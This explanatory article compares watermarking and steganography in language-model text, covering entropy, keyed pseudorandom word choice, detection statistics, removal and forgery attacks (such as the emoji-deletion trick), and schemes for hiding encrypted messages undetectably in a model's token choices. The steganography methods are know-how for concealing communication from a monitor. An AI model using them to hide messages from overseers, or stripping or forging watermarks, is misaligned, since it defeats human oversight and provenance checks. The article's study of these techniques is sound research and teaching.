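# Watermarking and steganography in generated text: shared techniques, different adversaries and different guarantees

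## How text can carry a hidden signal

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a letter or a photograph, so that an observer does not know the message exists. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence. A text watermark is closely related to steganography. It is a faint statistical pattern in the output of a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text a piece at a time) that lets someone with a secret key tell later that the text probably came from that model. Modern steganography and watermarking both replace random choices made while writing a text with choices that depend on a key.

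### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is usually explained with a prison story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons proposed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter, and any sign of a secret message will put them both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help, because an unreadable letter would also make the warden suspicious. They need to hide the plan in letters that read like ordinary ones. An ordinary letter with no hidden message is called a cover text, one that contains the plan is a stegotext, and the hidden bits are the payload.

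*On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces Simmons's prisoners' problem to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might hide forbidden data in the permitted data. That work was classified, so Simmons used the prison example to get academics to study the same problem.

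Anderson and Petitcolas also assume that the opponent knows the method, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for cryptography in 1883. Alice and Bob's only advantage over the warden is a secret key, a random string they shared beforehand.

A company that runs a language model may want to recognise the model's text when it turns up later, in an essay or under a blog post. Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk given during a year's leave at OpenAI, gives student plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda and the faking of someone's writing style as reasons to want this. The company's position is a little like Alice's, since it has a secret key and wants readers to notice nothing odd. But the company both writes and reads the signal, so there is no Bob, and the signal need only show that the text is marked. The company can also announce that its text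 carries a mark, whereas Alice would ruin her escape plan by doing so.

An alternative to hiding a signal in the text is to store everything the model writes and search the archive. Aaronson considered this and saw two difficulties. It is hard to tell someone whether a text is in the archive without exposing how other people have used the model. Also, some texts, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, are in the archive only because anybody would have written them the same way.

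### How a language model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's models have about 100,000 possible tokens, according to Aaronson. At each step, the network takes in the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A separate, much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This is why the same question usually gets a differently worded answer the second time.

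The draw is simple enough to do by hand. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". If the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of one half each, "grey" can cover the first half of a line from 0 to 1 and "overcast" the second. The computer generates a random number, say 0.31, which falls in the first half, so the next word is "grey".

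Entropy measures how much free choice there is at such a point. For possible next tokens with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair choice between "grey" and "overcast" has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If "grey" had a probability of 90%, the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits. After "2 + 2 =" there is almost nothing left. If "4" has a probability of 99.9% and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, and it would take nearly ninety such positions to add up to one coin toss. (Context matters here. In a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the near-certain answer is "5", as Anthropic points out, but it is still near-certain.)

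Alice and the company both depend on this entropy. Suppose Alice has a language model in her cell and has agreed with Bob that "grey" stands for 0 and "overcast" for 1. Whenever the model gives the two words equal probability, her choice can carry one bit of the plan. She should encrypt the plan first so that its bits look random and the warden doesn't notice one word appearing too often. If her letters follow exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones, she cannot on average hide more bits than the letters have entropy. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, builds this need for entropy into its theory by requiring that the conversation offer more than one probable thing to write at regular intervals.

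Low-entropy text can carry only a weak watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a standard programming loop, which people and models complete with much the same characters once they see its opening. Forcing a different choice there would spoil the text, and leaving the choice alone would add no signal. For this reason, Anthropic expects its watermark to be weaker in computer code and in factual passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for instance, the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". The signal may also be too weak to detect when a model only corrects the commas in a person's essay, because nearly all the words are the person's. A translation by the model is different because the model supplies every word.

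The randomness can also disappear. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. Anthropic warns that text from several of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes this or similar settings.

### Keys and pseudorandom functions

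The reader of the weather report doesn't know where the number 0.31 came from and has no reason to care. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but somebody who knows pi can later go through the list of moves and work out that the players probably used it.

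Pi is a poor secret, so cryptographers use a pseudorandom function instead. This is a rule that takes two inputs, a secret key and some piece of data, and returns a number. The same key and the same data always give the same number. To anyone without the key the numbers look like the results of fair dice. Cryptographers make "look like" precise with a game, which Hopper and colleagues set out formally. An outsider may send as many questions as time allows to a sealed box. The box contains either the keyed function or a table of truly random answers, and the outsider has to guess which. The outsider's advantage is

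$$\left|\Pr[\text{guess "function"} \mid \text{function}] - \Pr[\text{guess "function"} \mid \text{random table}]\right|$$

and the function counts as pseudorandom if no efficient outsider gets an advantage noticeably above zero. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. Their existence is equivalent to that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to run backwards, and most cryptographers believe in those.

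To watermark the weather report, the company feeds its key and the last few words into a pseudorandom function and uses the result in place of the random number. The word is still "grey" about half the time. But a key holder can later feed in the same key and the same few words, recover the number behind each choice, and check whether the words agree with the numbers, all without running the model again. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector needs only the text and the secret key.

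A second kind of key comes in pairs. The owner generates a private key and a public key together and publishes only the public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. The best-known uses are encryption, where anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the owner can read, and digital signatures. To sign a document, the owner computes a value from the exact document and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that value. Anthropic attaches a small signed note to the metadata of images and some other files that Claude produces.

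The text watermarks at Anthropic and OpenAI use the same secret key to add the mark and to detect it, so a company cannot share that key as freely as it could publish a public key. Researchers have also proposed publicly detectable watermarks, which the lecture notes of an MIT cryptography course treat as a separate class.

### Testing for a signal

Chance alone produces some agreement between a text and any key, so the key holder needs a statistical test. The simplest to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. Before each token, a keyed rule that depends on the previous token splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. A person who knows nothing of the split lands on green about half the time, as in tossing a coin. A model that favours green tokens lands there more often. If a text has $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the test computes

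$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

which is the surplus of green tokens, divided by the amount by which such a count typically varies. In a text of 200 tokens, chance predicts 100 green ones, give or take 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ is above 4, and here that takes at least 129 green tokens. An unmarked text gets that far about 3 times in 100,000.

That last figure is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the test wrongly flags. Whoever runs the test sets this rate by choosing the threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked text but also flags more unmarked text. Among a million human essays, a rate of 3 in 100,000 produces around 30 false alarms, and a rate of 1 in 100 produces 10,000.

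The test can also miss marked text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write 200-token news passages, the marked passages averaged about 160 green tokens and the test caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were low-entropy, and often the model was reciting something from its training data. Short texts are also hard to detect, because even if every token is green, a text needs 16 tokens before $z$ reaches 4.

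The false-positive rate of this kind of test does not depend on how people write, as long as the writer did not have the key. Detectors without a key, such as Pangram, look for habits of style that are common in AI text, and a person may happen to share those habits. But the keyed test's arithmetic treats every token as a separate coin toss. If the split happens to put "Obama" on the green side after "Barack", an article that repeats the name forty times collects forty green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to fix this by counting a repeated pair only the first time.

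### From altered documents to steered generation

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking in 13th-century Italy, where a wire in the mould left a thinner line in the damp sheet. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), digital versions arrived in the early 1990s, mainly because publishers and studios wanted to protect films, music and images from copying. As an early example in text, Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaks from her cabinet, had ministers' word processors programmed to encode the user's identity in the spacing between words.

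A mark hidden in a text's spacing is lost when someone retypes the page. Around 2001 Mikhail Atallah, a computer scientist at Purdue University, and Victor Raskin, a professor of English there, put the mark into the grammar instead. Purdue News' *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (2001) gives an example in which "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" became "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity." A key built on a large prime number determined which sentences to rearrange. Raskin said this was hard because a picture has plenty of redundancy (turn a few blue pixels red and the sky is still blue), while every word in a sentence means something.

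*The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity* (Topkara, Topkara and Atallah, 2006) describes a system that hides a signal by replacing words with synonyms, preferring ambiguous ones. It would replace the verb "impact" with "touch" rather than "affect", because "touch" has more senses and a program trying to undo the change would be more likely to go wrong. Any such method makes the document slightly worse, because the author has already chosen the words and the mark can only be added by changing them.

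A language model usually picks each token at random, so a signal can be added as the text is generated, without altering an existing document. Aaronson's 2022 proposal left the network unchanged and replaced only the source of the randomness. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens. Aaronson also proved an upper limit on the number of tokens a detector needs, given the average entropy of the text. A few months later, Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead raised the probability of a chosen set of "green" tokens, which alters the model's output but allows a very simple test.

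Commercial use followed. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, and Google has since built it into its Gemini models and released the code, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of the same method for Claude in 2026. OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, that October. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* describes it as an invisible statistical signal in the model's word choices, on by default only in the European Union, whose rules prompted both Anthropic and OpenAI to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

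## Who the adversary is and what counts as defeat

Watermarking and steganography can both hide a signal in word choices, but they face different adversaries and fail in different ways. A company can announce its watermark and still detect it, but Alice and Bob, who hide messages in their letters, fail as soon as the warden suspects a letter, even if he can't read the message in it.

### The warden

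The warden in Simmons's story only reads the messages. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* calls him a passive warden, who monitors the traffic and raises an alarm when he finds a hidden message. An active warden tries to remove every possible hidden message from the traffic.

A passive warden wins if he can tell stegotexts from cover texts better than he could by guessing. In *Steganography Security*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2018) say Alice and Bob also lose if the warden extracts the message. They consider that unlikely, so they concentrate on whether the carrier looks natural.

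Anderson's example of an active warden is the American postal censor of the Second World War. Censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches and replaced loose stamps, in case any of these carried a code. They also reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" The change was meant to destroy any hidden message, but the reply exposed one, since few bereaved people would ask that question. Ke and colleagues allow for this by separating the warden's goal from his actions. In steganography he only has to detect a hidden message, but he may interfere with the traffic to do so.

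An active warden with no limits could destroy every letter, and no technique would help. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prison with a censoring state that intercepts its citizens' messages. The state can reword a message but must preserve its apparent meaning, because people who noticed changes to their everyday messages might stop trusting the system or rebel.

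Perry and colleagues define two grades of interference. In the milder one the state makes only local edits. At least a fraction $\epsilon$ of all the runs of $k$ consecutive tokens in the original must still appear in the altered version. Take a letter of 200 tokens, with $k = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.8$. The letter contains 198 runs of three tokens, and at least 159 have to survive. Swapping one token in the middle breaks three runs, so the state can make about 13 swaps if it spreads them out. In the harsher grade it can paraphrase the whole letter. (The limit on local edits does not protect the meaning, as Perry and colleagues point out, because inserting the word "not" leaves nearly all the runs intact.)

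How much damage an active warden does also depends on how well he knows the medium. Anderson argues that if Alice can add a little noise to a picture without spoiling it, so can the warden. But her key determines which parts of the noise carry the message, and he can't tell which those are, so he only reduces the amount she can send. If he understands the medium at least as well as she does and the payload separates cleanly from the rest, he can replace the payload with noise and stop her completely. A warden with a good language model gets close to that position with text, because he can change the wording and keep the meaning. Perry and colleagues identify this weakness in Meteor, an earlier system that hides bits in a language model's word choices.

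Researchers disagree about whether destroying a message counts as a defeat. Ke and colleagues treat it as a question of robustness rather than security if the warden disrupts the channel without suspecting anybody, because Alice is still safe and can find another channel. Perry and colleagues consider disruption one of the censor's two main aims, alongside detection. Their view fits better where one authority handles all the mail and Alice has no other channel.

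### The remover and the forger

A watermark's attacker often already knows that the text carries a hidden signal, which in steganography would mean defeat for Alice. Anderson and Petitcolas drew this distinction for copyright marks in 1998. They wrote that an attacker defeats such a mark by making it useless, not by detecting it. For example, the attacker can remove the mark or add so many others that a court can't tell which one is genuine.

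*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI output, names removal and forgery as the attacker's two main objectives. A remover, such as a student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay, changes the text until the detector no longer flags it. A forger makes the detector flag something that the marked model did not write. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives the example of a forger who puts a company's mark on harmful content to blame the company. A forger need not have a particular victim. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who produces masses of marked text that no AI wrote, so that people stop relying on the detector.

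Both attackers have to end up with usable text, since anyone can get past a detector by handing in gibberish. A remover has more freedom than the censor, who has to preserve what somebody else meant to say. The student only needs an essay that earns the grade, and may not mind if its examples change. The student also writes the prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe a user asking the model to put an emoji between the words and then deleting the emojis, which disrupts the word sequences that many detectors check.

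Lin and colleagues capture both kinds of defeat in one rule. Let $t$ be the text that the attacker produces, and let $y$ stand for any of the answers that the attacker has obtained from the marked model. A detector that resists both attacks satisfies

$$\text{the detector flags } t \iff t \text{ is close to some } y$$

except with negligible probability. "Close" means that $t$ approximately copies part of $y$, according to a measure of similarity that the designer fixes in advance. A remover wins with a text that is close to one of the answers and escapes the flag. A forger wins with a flagged text that is far from all of them. The choice of measure matters a good deal. If it counts changed words, then "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" are close, and someone who makes that change has committed neither removal nor forgery under the rule.

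The older guarantee of soundness protects people who write independently of the key. It doesn't cover a forger, who has usually studied marked text, which does depend on the key.

The table compares the four adversaries. All of them know how the method works, and none of them has the secret key.

| Adversary | Knowledge | Access | Winning condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive warden | What ordinary letters look like | Reads every message and changes nothing | Tells stegotexts from cover texts better than by guessing |
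| Active warden | What ordinary letters look like | Reads every message and may reword it, within limits on the changes | Detects the hidden message, or stops Bob from recovering it |
| Remover | That the text probably carries a mark | Has the marked text, can usually request more, and may have another model to paraphrase it; sometimes can query the detector | The detector does not flag a text that is still close to the model's answer and still useful |
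| Forger | Which model or company to imitate | Can usually request marked text; sometimes can query the detector | The detector flags a text unlike anything the marked model wrote |

Some attackers try to obtain the watermark key. Zhao and colleagues consider this much harder than removing or forging a watermark, neither of which requires the key. An attacker who had the key could usually do both easily.

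### Who holds the key and who carries the text

In the prisoners' problem, Alice and Bob share the key and both want the message to arrive. If a friend of Bob's carries the letter, the friend has every reason to deliver it intact, even without knowing that it hides anything. If rain smudges a line, Bob can ask Alice to write again. With a watermark, the company normally keeps the key to itself, while the user has the text and may want to remove the mark. If a student's edits damage the mark in an essay, the company can't ask the student for a cleaner copy.

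Zhao and colleagues expect that most people will not try to remove a watermark, so even a fragile one can be useful, especially when detection does not harm the user. For example, a company might watermark its model's output to keep it out of the training data for the next model. Ordinary editing would remove some of the signal, but the company has little reason to expect a determined attempt to remove the watermark.

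The company also has to decide who may use the detector. Fernandez observes that an invisible mark is risky to remove because nobody without the detector can be certain the mark is gone. A public detector removes that uncertainty. A remover with unlimited queries can keep editing and testing the text until the flag disappears, and a detailed score helps them more than a yes-or-no answer.

Keeping the detector private causes other problems. Fairoze and colleagues describe someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record but doesn't want to send the summary to the company. They also describe a court case in which someone accuses a company of generating inappropriate text, and only that company can check whether the text carries its watermark. In steganography, Bob has neither problem because he reads the message himself and never has to convince anyone else of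 what it said.

### One subject or two

Researchers have long disagreed about whether steganography and watermarking are separate subjects. One solution is to give both a common name. The survey *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) uses its title for both hidden copyright notices and covert military communications.

Ke and colleagues describe watermarking and steganography as two branches of data hiding, and note that exposure breaks steganography but does not by itself break a watermark. Some copyright owners disclose their marks beforehand so that they can extract them later as proof. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that a steganographic message must never be visible, while visibility is optional for a watermark. They describe the watermark's adversary as trying to destroy, alter or remove it without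 doing much harm to the carrier.

Anderson and Petitcolas's definition of steganography covers any secret message embedded in a cover, and their examples include a copyright mark and a serial number. But they also say that copyright marking differs significantly from the classical steganography of the prisoners' problem, because the attacker has a different goal.

The argument that watermarking and steganography are nearly one subject comes mostly from people who work with generated text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write "watermarking/steganography" when they describe earlier work with neural language models. Fernandez calls the watermarking of generated content "very close" to generative steganography, in which a model writes the stegotext from scratch instead of altering an existing cover text. He says they differ in focus, with steganography putting secrecy ahead of robustness.

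Recent constructions support Fernandez's view that watermarking and steganography are close. Perry and colleagues build one of their steganographic systems out of watermarks, and Lin and colleagues use a steganographic scheme as a component of their watermark. Lin and colleagues list three differences between that component and a watermark, none of which concerns a warden. The component carries a message, whereas a watermark need only give a yes or no. It does not protect against false positives. It also works in blocks of fixed length, though they say this hardly matters.

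The difference in focus is also shrinking. Perry and colleagues want steganography that survives tampering, and Lin and colleagues insist on an undetectable watermark. But a company wants undetectability so that its customers get text as good as before, while Alice, the prisoner, wants it so that she isn't caught and put in solitary confinement. Zhao and colleagues explain that undetectability preserves quality because any efficient measure of quality that found a difference between marked and unmarked output would itself be an efficient way to tell them apart.

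### Three borderline cases

It makes more sense to distinguish watermarking from steganography by whether exposure would defeat whoever hid the signal than by whether people know about the signal. Suppose a company marks its chatbot's output for a year without telling anyone, then announces it in a blog post. The announcement doesn't defeat the company, because its detector can still read the year's marked text. If the distinction depended on public knowledge, the company would have been practising steganography until the post and watermarking afterwards, which is odd because the old output didn't change.

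The story about Margaret Thatcher's word processors is closer to the border between watermarking and steganography. Ministers who heard about the spacing could retype a document before leaking it, so the scheme depended on their ignorance much as Alice depends on the warden's. But any document already leaked with its spacing intact would still identify the culprit. To accuse a minister openly, somebody would also have to explain how the spacing worked, and Anderson and Petitcolas warn that designers of marks meant as evidence should expect hostile expert witnesses to examine those marks in open court. Alice's message, by contrast, can succeed without anyone else learning that it existed.

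A watermark that carries a user number is harder to classify by technique. Anderson and Petitcolas call such a mark a fingerprint and compare it to a hidden serial number. Like a steganographic message, it has a payload. Numbering a million users takes 20 bits, and Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that practical text watermarks typically carried no more than a few. But a company can also identify users without a payload, by giving each one a separate key for an ordinary yes-or-no mark and checking which key matches. It then has to try a million keys on every text, so it needs a much stricter threshold than it would for one key. Otherwise some keys would match by chance. Conversely, Fernandez notes that a scheme with a payload becomes a yes-or-no mark if the company embeds one fixed message everywhere and counts how many bits match.

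The two practices differ in their opponents, since both can carry a payload. An attacker can remove or forge a user number, and *Warfare* (2023) describes both attacks for generated images. A malicious user erases the mark so that the provider can't track him, or puts a victim's mark on a malicious image so that the provider blames the victim. User numbers, unlike a uniform mark, also give customers a reason to pool their differently marked copies. Anderson and Petitcolas mention their own system for broadcast soundtracks, in which more than four subscribers must collude to remove all the evidence that identifies them.

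The remaining case is a message that everybody knows about but only the recipient can read. Normally this is encryption, which Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish from steganography. They describe a British police force that worried about criminals monitoring its radios and found that encrypting the traffic was not enough, because the criminals noticed encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them.

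An encrypted message can also be embedded in generated text, however, through the same keyed word choices that hide a secret one. Alice loses if the warden knows she has embedded a message, however strong the cipher. A company that embeds an encrypted user number and discloses this in its terms of service still gets what it intended as long as outsiders can't read the number. The embedding method could be identical in both texts.

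An encrypted message that everybody can see may even serve as the cover for another one. Perry and colleagues describe a scheme by Horel and colleagues for a dictatorship that keeps a copy of every citizen's decryption key. Encryption uses some random numbers, so the same note can produce many different ciphertexts. Alice encrypts an innocent note again and again until a function of the ciphertext and a key that only she and Bob share gives the bit that she wants to send. The state decrypts the note and finds nothing unusual. This is steganography, despite the encrypted message in plain view, because Alice loses if the state suspects the extra bit. (An active warden can destroy it easily, by decrypting the note and encrypting it again with fresh random numbers.)

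Steganography and watermarking are better distinguished by what each has to prevent than by technique. Steganography fails when someone suspects a hidden message. A watermark fails when the detector misses text that it should flag or flags text that the model never wrote. Some systems have to prevent both kinds of failure, as Thatcher's did if the ministers were ready to retype the documents. A security proof against one opponent may therefore offer little assurance against another. Zhao and colleagues describe an undetectable watermark by Christ and colleagues that would satisfy Alice's need for secrecy, but in its basic form, changing a single token in the opening stretch of an answer is enough to remove it.

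## The shared technique: keyed word choice

The simplest ways to hide a signal in a text don't change its words. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several characters that take up no space on a screen. Alice could type one of them after a word to mean 1 and a different one to mean 0, and a company could mark its chatbot's answers with the same characters. Doubled spaces also work, as do Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Alice can put a hundred invisible characters after a single word, and they work even in a list of prime numbers, where the writer has no choice of words. But a warden who displays the character codes catches Alice at once, and a student who retypes an essay removes the company's mark.

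A signal in the choice of words survives retyping and adds no odd characters. Alice replaces the model's random numbers with her encrypted message, and the company replaces them with numbers it computes from its key.

### A message that picks the words

When two words are equally likely, Alice's choice between them can carry one bit. Usually the model offers more words, with unequal probabilities. Suppose she has written "The soup today was" and the model gives four possible next words:

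| Next word | Probability | Bits it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 0 |
| cold | 1/4 | 10 |
| thin | 1/8 | 110 |
| salty | 1/8 | 111 |

Alice encrypts her plan so that its bits look like coin tosses, then reads the bits from the left until they match an entry in the table. If they begin 11010, she writes "thin" for 110 and uses the remaining bits, starting with 10, to choose the next word. Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so every word appears exactly as often as in the model's ordinary writing. Bob runs the same model on the same opening, gets the same probabilities and the same table, and turns "thin" back into 110. Once he has recovered all the bits, he decrypts them.

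The average payload of this choice is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3=1.75 \text{ bits}$$

which is exactly its entropy, because a word with probability $p$ stands for $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

The table matches the model's probabilities exactly only because each one is a half, a quarter or an eighth. If "hot" had a probability of 90% and "cold" 10%, the best table would still give one bit to each, and Alice would write "cold" half the time. A warden with the same model would soon notice. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a position where "coli" is almost certain and a table of this kind makes the alternatives far too common.

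Range coding, a data-compression technique from 1979, avoids the problem by treating the whole message as one number. In Yan and Murawaki's example, the 16-bit message is the number 20,219 out of 65,536 possibilities. Alice draws a line from 0 to 65,536 and gives each possible first token a stretch in proportion to its probability. The most likely token has a probability of 0.65 and covers 0 to 42,598.4. Her number lies in that stretch, so she writes that token. The stretch then becomes the new line, which she divides in proportion to the probabilities for the second token. She stops when the line is so short that its midpoint rounds to 20,219. Bob uses the tokens to narrow the line in the same way, then rounds its midpoint to recover the number.

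Choosing a token with probability $p$ shrinks the line to a fraction $p$ of its length, which determines $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of the message. A token with a probability of 90% determines about 0.15 bits, and Alice never has to round that to a whole number.

Plain range coding still distorts the probabilities a little. Of the 65,536 possible messages, 42,599 fall in the first token's stretch, so that token appears with probability 0.650009 instead of 0.65. The error grows as the line shrinks, and once only three whole numbers remain, each token's probability must be a multiple of one third. The same message bits also steer successive draws, and this reuse of randomness can leave traces for a warden to find.

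Yan and Murawaki solve both problems with a keyed rotation. Before each token, Alice and Bob compute the same number between 0 and 1 from their shared key. Alice moves her message along the line by that fraction of the line's length, wrapping around to the start if it passes the end. If the keyed number is 0.5, then 20,219 moves to 52,987, which is outside the first token's stretch, so she writes a different token. The message is now equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. Bob knows all the rotations and undoes them in reverse order.

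On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this method hid 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy, so a 128-bit message takes about 22 tokens. Meteor, the earlier system that a warden can defeat by rewording the text, used 72% of the entropy in its basic form. Discop, a scheme from 2023, used 39% in its basic form and 95% in a much slower one. Range coding is slightly inconvenient because Alice and Bob must agree on the length of the message beforehand.

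Newer chat models leave much less room for a hidden message, because one next word often has nearly all the probability. Pang and Bai (2026) measured an average entropy of about 0.8 bits per token for Mistral and 1.6 for Qwen2, two models with roughly 7 billion parameters, in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. Their own scheme hid almost that many bits per token, while Meteor hid 0.60 on Mistral and 0.96 on Qwen2. At 0.8 bits per token, a 128-bit message needs about 160 tokens, seven times as many as with GPT-2.

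Pang and Bai use more of the entropy by letting Bob remain uncertain about the message for a while. Earlier schemes mostly require each token to determine specific bits immediately, which wastes any leftover entropy. Here Alice and Bob keep a list of up to about a million possible beginnings of the message. At every position, they use the key to assign each candidate a token drawn according to the model's probabilities, and Alice writes the token assigned to the true candidate. Bob removes every candidate with a different token, so a token with a probability of 1/4 leaves about a quarter of them. When the list is at most half its maximum size, he extends each remaining candidate into two, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. A few wrong candidates may last to the end, so Alice also sends 20 extra bits that both can derive from the key, and Bob keeps the candidate that ends with them.

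### A key that picks the words

A company that wants to mark its model's text has no message to send, so it steers the choice of words with the keyed numbers alone. Published methods differ mainly in how strongly they steer it.

In the green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the program multiplies the weight of every green token by a fixed factor and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a factor of 7.4, green tokens that together had half of the total probability rise to 88%. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99%, that token still has at least 93% after the change, so the method rarely forces the model to choose an unsuitable token.

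The detector recomputes the lists and counts. With half the vocabulary green at each step, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens just passes the threshold of 4:

$$z=\frac{130-100}{7.07}=4.24$$

If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, only 50 green tokens are expected by chance, so 130 would be far stronger evidence. The method changes the model's probabilities, so a company has to give up some text quality to get a clearer signal.

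Aaronson's proposal, often called the Gumbel method after a probability distribution, keeps the probabilities intact. The key and the preceding tokens give every possible next word $v$ its own number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word the probability $p_v$, the program writes the word with the highest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

In Alice's soup sentence, the numbers might come out like this:

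| Next word | Probability | Keyed number $R$ | $R^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| cold | 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| thin | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| salty | 1/8 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The program writes "cold", although "hot" was twice as likely, because the keyed number for "cold" was unusually large. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, Meta, 2026) describes the rule as a race in which each word $v$ covers a distance of $-\ln R_v$ at a speed of $p_v$, where $R_v$ is the word's keyed number and $p_v$ is its probability. The program writes the word that finishes first. If the keyed numbers behave like random ones, each word is chosen with exactly its probability $p_v$.

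The detector looks up $R$ for each word in the text and adds up the scores $-\ln(1-R)$. For "cold" the score is 2.30. In unmarked text the scores average 1. In marked text, a word with a probability of $1/n$ has won its race with an average score of

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

A word with a probability of one half therefore averages 1.5, and one with a probability of an eighth averages 2.72. A word that was certain averages 1, the same as in unmarked text, so forced words add nothing to the signal. The soup sentence averages 1.95 over its four words. A hundred such choices add up to about 195 in marked text and about 100, give or take 10, in unmarked text.

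The drawback of this strong signal is that the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the word, so the same question always gets the same answer. The same race also runs again whenever the last few tokens repeat, as they often do in computer code. One remedy is to draw the word at random when a sequence repeats and, as with the green list, to score each repeated sequence only once.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method and the basis of Anthropic's, keeps more variety by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, sometimes with repeats. In every round, a keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the program compares the candidates in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random.

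If a model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of one half each, and the program draws two candidates for a single round, it draws one of each half the time. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins all of those mixed pairs, and its probability rises to 3/4. Under a different key "overcast" has the advantage, and averaged over keys both words keep their probability of one half. Over many positions like this one, 62.5% of the written words have a 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The detector averages the 1s and 0s. A second round adds less, because the first has already used up some of the entropy. SynthID-Text normally runs thirty rounds, which would take about a billion candidates, so the program calculates the resulting probabilities directly.

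OpenAI's textGrain watermark fixes in advance how much of the randomness the key may remove. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the method. At each position, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, fill a table with a random score for every combination of block and column, and select one column. It then favours the blocks that score highly in that column, but averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability the model gave it. The key may also remove at most a fraction $\beta$ of the token's entropy, which is the entropy budget. Finally, the program draws a word from the chosen block according to the model's own probabilities.

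Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are in separate blocks, and there are two columns, one favouring each word. With a budget of zero, the program ignores the column and chooses each word half the time. With a budget of 100%, the column determines the word. A budget of 28% lets the program write the favoured word 80% of the time. Someone who knows the column then has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the word, down from 1 bit, so the same question can still get different answers. The detector recomputes the blocks, the table and the column, looks up the score for each word's block and adds up the scores.

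OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*. Sander and colleagues, who work for a competitor, agree that textGrain detected more marked text than earlier methods when the answers were equally varied. They object that it delays each token by 1 to 3 milliseconds in their implementation and by 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal one.

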